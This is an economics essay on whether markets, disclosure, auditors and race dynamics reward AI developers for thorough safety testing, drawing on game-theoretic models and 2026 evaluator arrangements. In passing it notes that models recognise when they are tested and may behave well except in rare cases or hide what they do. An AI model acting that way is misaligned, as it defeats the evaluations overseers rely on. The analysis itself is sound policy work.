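Employees and recruits may be better judges than customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on them in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. Because skilled staff are scarce, this is a reputational reward that doesn't depend on customers noticing the practice. The evidence for it is Amodei's own account, however. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to look like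 a good cultural fit, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Recruits also know a company mainly from the outside, so they can reward a published policy more easily than a properly completed test.

### Why silence doesn't give a developer away

A developer could publish what it knows about its model's safety. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under the right conditions, sellers will do this without a law requiring it. Suppose five developers know their models' chances of a serious failure, which are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 6%. The developers at 2% and 4% gain by publishing, and buyers then assume 8% for those still silent. Now the developer at 6% gains by publishing, and then the one at 8% does too. The developer at 10% has no reason to publish, but buyers can infer from its silence that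 it is the worst.

Disclosure can reward safety only if each developer knows its own safety figure and buyers know that it does. Publishing the figure must also cost little, and buyers must be able to understand it and rely on it. Several of these conditions do not hold for alignment.

The weakest point is what developers know about their own models. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so even a diligent developer may not know how its model will behave elsewhere, and one that cut its tests short knows even less. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller can hide bad news if buyers think the seller may have none. In the example, suppose buyers think each developer has an even chance of not knowing its own figure. If the developers at 8% and 10% know their figures, they can stay silent, and buyers will estimate their risk at only 6.9% because they might be among the developers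 that don't know.

A rule that forces developers to publish their test results can make safety even harder for buyers to see. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that sellers may respond to such a rule by not testing, because only a seller that has not tested can then publish nothing. Without the rule, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. A law that also requires testing removes this way out, but then somebody has to check that the tests were adequate.

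Disclosures can be unreliable even if no developer lies. The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and decides which to describe at length in its system card, so it can choose tests that its model passes and report every result truthfully. A developer may also have a good reason to hold details back, since an exact account of how a safeguard fails would help an attacker. Buyers can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding details for this reason or to make its model look safer.

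Even a complete and honest report may be hard to use. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results become less accurate as researchers move from a single model to systems of many agents. So two companies may each publish hundreds of pages, and a buyer may still be unable to tell which model is safer. Disclosure works best for a quality with a common scale, such as a car's fuel consumption, and alignment does not yet have such a scale.

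### What an auditor adds, and who pays for it

An outside auditor can provide some of the information buyers lack. It can see confidential results, apply the same tests to several developers, and distinguish a company that found nothing wrong from one that did not look. It can also detect rushed testing before a failure harms anyone. In the reputation example, the chance of exposure had to be one in six. An auditor could achieve this by inspecting one release in six at random, as long as it always noticed unfinished tests and published its findings, and customers left in response. If it noticed unfinished tests only half the time, it would have to inspect one release in three.

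But the auditor has to be willing to publish bad news about the company that hired it. Suppose it has n equally valuable clients, and that it loses one if it publishes a critical report and all of them if it is caught being lenient. Honesty then pays only if the chance of being caught is at least 1/n. With 200 clients, a 0.5% chance is enough to keep the auditor honest. With six, the chance must be at least 17%, and with only one, the auditor loses no more by being caught than by being honest. Having few sellers makes it easier for buyers to track sellers' reputations, but it also leaves auditors with few clients, which makes it harder for them to build reputations of their own. Field evidence from other industries suggests that it is right to worry about auditors being paid by the companies they audit.

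Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that buyers can learn very little from an audit even when the auditor never lies. In his model, a single certifier tests products accurately and decides in advance what to reveal and what to charge. If products are worth anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and buyers assume the worst about a seller without a certificate, the certifier can issue the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers value a certified product at the average, 50, and an uncertified one at zero, so every seller will pay up to 50 for the certificate, even though buyers learn nothing from it. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but his certifiers cannot be bribed. If they can, competition may instead reward the most lenient certifier.

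Quality is fixed in Lizzeri's model, but AI developers choose how much to test. A certificate that every developer gets is uninformative and also weakens the incentive to test, because companies get the same reward whether or not they test thoroughly.

### The audit arrangements of autumn 2026

Developers promised much more outside scrutiny in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

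| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment, safeguards, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Anthropic | No reporting standard yet, though evaluators may report incidents and inform the public |
| METR at Anthropic (in talks in September) | Parts of the same work | METR | No reporting standard yet |
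| White House Accord | Whether the company's own controls work as intended | Left open | A committee of the company's board |

The embedded evaluators have the wider task of examining training as well as finished models, which matters because a developer can cut corners long before release. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can follow the decisions behind a model and speak directly to employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors answer to the state, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluator.

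Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly but wants pooled or government money to replace this in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that its pay should not depend on its findings.

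Accenture appears to fail the second of these conditions. Anthropic had earlier announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A critical report could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. But Accenture also has many clients outside AI who might think less of it if it covered up a serious problem. It will also evaluate other developers, and Anthropic will use other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A developer would find it harder to keep several evaluators quiet than one.

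METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which would avoid the problem of payment. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. There may not be many people who understand these models well and have no connection to the companies that build them.

Access also depends on what employees feel able to tell an evaluator. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors. Balesni said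 his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

The Accord covers more companies but requires less of the auditor. Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, to have an internal team check the controls, and to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a developer that faithfully carries out a modest testing programme could pass, while one that falls behind on an ambitious programme could fail.

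The internal team and the auditor both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the problems get fixed. This could improve safety if the directors care about it or fear being sued. But customers still don't learn which developer was thorough, so r, the chance that buyers can tell, stays the same in the two-developer model. Customers learn only that a company has signed. All six signed, so signing, like Lizzeri's certificate, cannot help customers choose between the large American developers.

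Reports would be more useful if they were comparable, but that would require common tests. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. In November, Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators, and said that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

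Illinois SB 315 is intended to legally require outside audits of the largest developers. A legal requirement prevents a company from dropping the audit when it becomes inconvenient. But if the company still chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient. Customers also learn more only if somebody has to publish the findings in a form they can compare.

California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. An auditor's honesty depends on the chance that leniency will be exposed, and the bill would raise that chance, but it would not change who pays for the audit.

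As introduced, California's SB 813, also from 2025, let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave the developer of a certified model a defence against some claims for injury or damage. A developer would then want the certificate even if no buyer had heard of it. But the defence also lowers L, the developer's own cost of a failure. If developers could choose a lenient certifier, they might get the protection without doing the testing, which would give them more reason to rush a release than before.

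### Business customers who pay for safety

The most serious challenge to the lemons argument is that certain buyers do reward safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider that sells to businesses rather than to the public. In his example, competing travel agencies use the provider's model to run their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, but the provider still has a reason to make its model safer.

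The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes with the other agencies for customers. If the provider trains on n examples and an agency adds k of its own, the agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when training is minimal. The exponent β measures how fast accidents fall as training increases. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's general data is less suited to travel bookings than the agency's own data.

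Each agency has a target level of training and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. The target is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of an extra example and A is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs. A provider that does more safety training saves the agency either accidents or training costs, which makes the model more valuable to the agency. The provider gets part of that extra value through a higher fee, so it profits from safety even though it isn't liable for accidents.

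Competition between the agencies strengthens their demand for safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. It counts that business as a gain, although for the agencies as a group it is only a transfer. Each therefore values a cut in its costs more than the group would, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With four agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is two. If β is 1, each agency then aims for 41% more safety training than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. In the two-developer model, rivalry led companies to spend too little on safety. Here it leads the agencies to spend more than suits them as a group.

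Adding competitors does not always make the product safer. Total safety training can fall as the first few arrive and rise once there are many. In the same example, going from two agencies to four lowers each agency's target by about an eighth, because each sells less and has less to protect. The provider's incentive to train rises with the number of agencies, because one round of its training helps every customer.

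The provider may still invest too little in safety. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it gets half of what its safety training is worth to the agencies. When ρ is 0.5 and the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider uses only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference at greater expense, so the travellers' chatbot is no less safe. If the provider does all the safety training, no one makes up the difference, and the chatbot can be less safe than would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay jointly for more training, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to do.

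All of this depends on Tsoy's assumption that, when agencies negotiate, they can see how much safety training the provider has done and know how far it will reduce their accidents. If they could not see the level of training, the fee would depend on the level they expected. The provider could then do less, charge the same and keep the savings. Agencies would foresee this and pay only what they would for a model with no extra safety training, which is Akerlof's result. If they could see the level one time in three, the provider's reward for extra safety would be a third of what Tsoy calculates.

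The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of safety. A travel agency with 100,000 conversations a month can run two models side by side and count the wrong answers and complaints. A private user cannot do this, so business customers may reward reliability well even if the public does not. Tsoy limits his model to such errors, which have a lower impact and become less frequent with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. An agency's complaint count would not reveal a model that behaved well except in rare circumstances, or one that hid what it was doing. The agency also would not pay to prevent harm to strangers unless the law made it bear the cost.

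The model also leaves out timing, so it has no first-mover advantage. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which customers choose a provider before it sets its safety level and find it costly to switch afterwards. Competition then lowers fees but leaves safety unchanged. Since customers have already chosen, no provider can win them by being safer or releasing sooner. The extension therefore cannot show whether the reward for safety would outweigh a developer's gain of 15 from rushing in the worked example.

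Tsoy's results on regulation also assume that the agencies, as customers, can observe the provider's safety training. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider then changes only the fee, because the provider charges the agencies for the risk it takes over. If the agencies could not observe the training, the transfer would matter a great deal, since a provider that trained less would pay for some of the resulting accidents itself. A required minimum level of training for the provider never lowers total safety training in his model, although too strict a minimum could drive the provider out of the market. But he assumes that a regulator can audit that minimum perfectly, which no auditor can yet do for alignment.

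## How much safety competitors give up in models of a single race

The two-developer model allowed only thorough, quick or limited release. A real developer can stop testing after any number of weeks, so it also has to decide how careful to be. Several formal models treat safety as a matter of degree. In most of them, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, one competitor wins, and everyone suffers if the winner's technology causes a disaster. These models describe races to build a transformative AI system or a new weapon, not product releases, but they allow exact calculations of how much competition reduces safety.

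### The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI is used, so the probability of disaster depends directly on the winner's precautions and not on the losers'.

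A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Companies can have a high e without any hostility, for example if the winner takes the whole market.

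Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, since it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. It then wins and expects a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

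s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader's payoff is s, so it wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team's payoffs show why the leader can't be more careful:

| Leader's safety | Second team stays behind | Second team overtakes |
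|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | just under 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | just under 0.8 |

Both teams would be better off if the leader took every precaution and the other let it win. They would get 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.4 and 0.2. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but only the second team would gain by departing from the better outcome. If the leader knew that its rival would take every precaution, it would do the same and still win. Cutting safety is therefore not a dominant strategy for the leader, and a binding promise from the second team alone would make the race safe.

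The leader's safety depends heavily on the size of its lead. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 reduces safety to 0.2. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, even if they mind losing only slightly, so disaster is certain. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins the race, however small the difference.

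Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines another way, in which companies agree beforehand to donate part of any enormous profits. Let τ be the share they pledge, and w how much a company minds the money going to charity, on the same scale as e. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). If companies pledge half and value donated money at 80% of money they keep, w is 0.2, and an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28. In the example, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and both companies expect to be better off despite the donation.

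However, if a company puts no value on donations, its w is 1 and the pledge does not change enmity. The payoffs from winning and losing shrink in the same proportion, so the company is just as keen to win. The pledge therefore makes the race safer only if companies care about something besides their own profit.

### Why more teams and more knowledge can increase the danger

In the full model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ. A high μ means that ability matters more than risk-taking, and it lowers the risk of disaster in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues compare three versions, which differ in what the teams know. If μ is 2 and e is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

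| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows, for different reasons. A team that knows nothing about capabilities weighs a slightly better chance of winning against the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, that is only one case in n, so each added team gives it less reason to be careful. Its safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. When teams know all the capabilities, adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two, and a smaller lead means less safety. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

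Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Knowing about capabilities can increase the risk because teams can tell when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If the teams know everyone's capability, a strong leader also takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But with two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is lower when all capabilities are public (67%) than when teams know only their own (78%).

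Complete ignorance is the safest of the three, but developers can't choose it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table.

In this model, each new team brings its own capability to the race, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider an industry with a fixed pool of resources. When more firms share the pool, the industry as a whole shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and, if it arrives, is more likely to cause doom. Giving each firm more resources also brings AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues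 find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor improve welfare in some circumstances.

### What changes when luck helps decide the winner

Research involves luck, so a team with a slightly better score does not always finish first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model for two states developing a military technology. A number m, called decisiveness, describes how reliably the higher score wins. When the scores differ by 0.2, the state with the higher score wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m becomes very large, the result approaches the rule that safety equals the lead divided by enmity.

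Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state has less reason to cut precautions when doing so improves its chances only a little. Luck also affects whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut precautions to get ahead. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit of discovering a large gap when decisiveness is high, as Armstrong and colleagues found for high enmity, but the benefit is greater when luck plays a larger part. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became the safer condition once decisiveness (m) fell below 6.

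Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. Many AI releases build on existing technology. If decisiveness is high for them, a developer may become less careful when it learns that its rival is about to release a similar model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues take their examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme without proving their claims. American officials believed the United States was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, gave public proof of a small Soviet lead in satellites, and the United States hurried its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of information and gap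 between the rivals, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. In a long race, each side may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. Each side then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can cut their safety by as much as 45%. AI companies are in a similar position when several release models, since any of the models could cause a serious failure.

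### When safer technology makes a disaster more likely

Competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. There is still only one race, but a state can wait before acting, and it can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely.

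In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead of the other. Their choices depend on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state deploys it. If this chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back while one is ahead, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states use the most powerful version if they draw level. Below about 17%, they always use it. Research that lowers this chance from just above one of these thresholds to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Once it is below about 17%, further reductions lower the overall chance.

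The same thing can happen in the two-developer model of product releases. Suppose that a failure costs the developer responsible 300, more than in the worked example, and everything else stays the same, with safety hidden from buyers. A quick release wins customers worth 15 and saves 4 in testing, but adds 24 to expected losses from failure, so both developers test thoroughly and their models fail 2% of the time. Now suppose that better training methods cut the failure rate after a quick release from 10% to 6%. A quick release then adds only 12 to expected losses, so both developers hurry and their models fail 6% of the time, three times as often as before the improvement. Customers would be safer than they were at the start only if the failure rate for quick releases fell below 2%.

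This is a reason to combine safety research with rules about its use, not to avoid the research. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity between the states is high, because they would deploy their most powerful technology anyway. These results describe the equilibrium with the lowest risk, but where several equilibria exist, the states may end up in a riskier one.

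A second finding partly contradicts the rule that the closest races are the most dangerous. If the states strongly want to avoid losing and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of working, the race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when they are level. The laggard can compete only by deploying its newest technology, which it understands least. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If the laggard has little chance of winning, or cares less about losing, it waits and the race is safer. So a developer slightly behind the leader may have more reason to cut its tests than one that is level or far behind.

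### How much the prize and the shared danger each speed up a race

Competitors in these models give up safety partly to win a prize and partly because each ignores the harm a disaster would do to the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures these two causes separately. The model has three laboratories and covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

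Each of the three laboratories chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about controlling its models when it reaches a given level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

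In Gan's model of three laboratories, a laboratory accepts another month of delay if this sufficiently reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the industry would accept a month's delay if it reduced this hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just makes up for getting its profits a month later. A laboratory choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, because the rest of the harm falls on the other two, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 points. Delay also worsens its chances of winning the prize, which raises the requirement to 8.3 points.

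| Forces at work | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay (percentage points) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shared hazard | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

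The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for completion dates, and he reports the other figures directly. The tiny research shares are less extreme than they look, because he assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a laboratory's computing power is more than three times the amount a racing laboratory uses for research at the start.

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which force one removes first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under a common rule. Removing the shared-hazard problem first lowers it to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The two shares average 65%, but neither is the prize's true share, because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the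 hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to justify giving up any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

The share of the difference due to each cause also changes with the level of danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 69% of the difference when removed first and 20% when removed second, for an average of 44%. On average, then, more of the difference comes from laboratories ignoring the harm to others.

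#### What the calibration can support

Gan assumed the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies, taking all three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be for laboratories to race at this speed, and what a common rule would change, but it cannot show that they do race at this speed.

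The calibration fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories settle on a 50% research share. In a short takeoff, each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, so moving past that level quickly avoids more risk. If Gan keeps the original strength of contest, the laboratories race even faster, with research shares as high as 95%.

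The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience and the shared hazard would then be enough to push laboratories past 50%, so the model could explain the race without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and he argues that the figure in his model should be higher. But someone who thought 10% was right for a full-speed takeoff could not use his calibration to argue that the prize drives the race.

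Delay helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. If laboratories learned nothing about safety, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow them. His 69-month figure also depends on the industry being able to wait indefinitely. If a common rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

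#### One laboratory's restraint, open research and the White House Accord

One laboratory acting alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained laboratory no longer adding much danger itself, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not slowed down.

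Open research has a much larger effect. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also make every other laboratory's models more capable, and therefore more dangerous, including the models on which its own survival depended. Each would then take into account all the danger its research created, and the industry would slow to the pace set by the common rule.

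This result holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately, because a laboratory that published late or kept some research private would regain a lead. The model also leaves out foreign competitors that could use the findings, and it counts only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, which excludes misuse of published research. Sharing everything once and then racing separately could have the opposite effect, because it would leave the teams with equal capabilities, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues equally capable teams take no precautions.

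Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and laboratories gain as much from hurrying as before. Audits could make laboratories do more safety work, but the laboratories would respond by speeding up. If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories would raise the share used for research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety share under a common rule.

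The prediction about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that laboratories choose their research shares freely, even under the Accord. The model has no auditors, boards or releases, so it leaves out the possibility that an auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a company's board to delay a release. A fall of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement, although Gan emphasises the gap between 53.6% and 4.1%.

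### Races without customers

None of these models includes a buyer who compares products by their safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams compete for a prize. In the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues, states seek a military or political advantage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues refer to the size of a market, but their firms trade off speed against the risk of doom. In Gan's model, laboratories provide computing power to customers, but the revenue is not part of the laboratories' payoffs.

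A developer in these models is therefore careful only because it would suffer in a disaster. This is equivalent to a market where buyers cannot see how safe a product is, so the models cannot show whether buyers would reward a thoroughly tested release or how many would need to notice it. Gan's figures of 18 and 69 months describe a choice about the pace of research over several years, so they cannot be used to predict how many weeks of testing a company will cut from its next release.

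A small change to the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much customers could matter. If they reward visible safety enough to offset a fraction b of what precautions take off a team's score, that score becomes c − (1 − b)s. The second team then has to give up more safety to overtake, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/(e(1 − b)), up to 1. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 when b is 0.5, and reaches the maximum of 1 when b is 0.6.

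The finding that information increases danger concerns what competitors know about each other's capabilities. A rival may learn from a system card how close it is to the developer, which could make it hurry. But customers may also learn how well the developer tested its model, and could reward the developer for taking its time. These models include only the effect on the rival, so they provide no argument against publishing safety results.

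## When restraint can last in models of repeated competition

The races described so far happen once, so a team that cuts its safety work never meets the same rivals again. AI companies release new models every few months, and if one of them rushes a release, the others can respond by rushing their next ones. Expecting this response can make thorough testing profitable even when customers cannot see the testing, as long as a company cares enough about later releases and its rivals find out when it rushes.

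### How retaliation can sustain thorough testing

In the worked example of the two-developer model, a developer earned 42 from a release if both tested thoroughly, 57 if only it hurried, 15 if only its rival hurried, and 30 if both hurried. Suppose the developers face this choice at every release and each follows what game theorists call a grim trigger, testing thoroughly until the other hurries and then hurrying at every release after that.

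A developer that breaks the pattern gains 15 on one release and loses 12 on every later one, because it then earns 30 instead of 42. With δ again standing for today's value of a unit of profit at the next release, testing is the better choice when

15 ≤ 12δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 15/27, or about 0.56.

With δ at 0.9, the lost profits are worth 108, about seven times the gain of 15. A temporary punishment would also be enough. If both developers rushed the next two releases and then went back to testing, the lost profits would be worth 20.5.

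Future releases count for less if they may never happen. If δ would otherwise be 0.9, the threat of retaliation works only when the chance that the contest ends before the next release is below 38%. The contest might end because one company pulls far ahead or runs out of money. If both developers know which release will be the last, the threat fails altogether. Nobody can retaliate after the last release, so both will rush it. Neither then has anything to lose by rushing the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release.

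Even when the threat works, it is still an equilibrium for both developers to always hurry, because a developer whose rival always hurries can only lose by testing. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With δ at 0.9, a developer whose rival uses the grim trigger expects 420 in total if it does the same and 327 if it always hurries. Against a rival that always hurries, it expects 285 from the grim trigger and 300 from always hurrying. If it is more than 14% sure that its rival is using the grim trigger, it should start by testing. With δ at 0.6, that threshold rises to 83%.

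### Why hidden testing matters more when the game repeats

So far the rival has found out before its next release. Suppose instead that there is a detection lag of k releases. The developer that hurries then collects the extra 15 k times before the losses of 12 begin, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ 15/27.

| Detection lag (releases) | Smallest δ that sustains testing | With δ at 0.9, how sure a developer must be of its rival |
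|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 66% |
| 6 | 0.91 | No level is enough |

When the lag is long, restraint also lasts only if the contest has a small chance of ending. With a lag of four releases and δ at 0.9 before accounting for that chance, the chance must be below about 4% per release, compared with 38% when the rival finds out at once.

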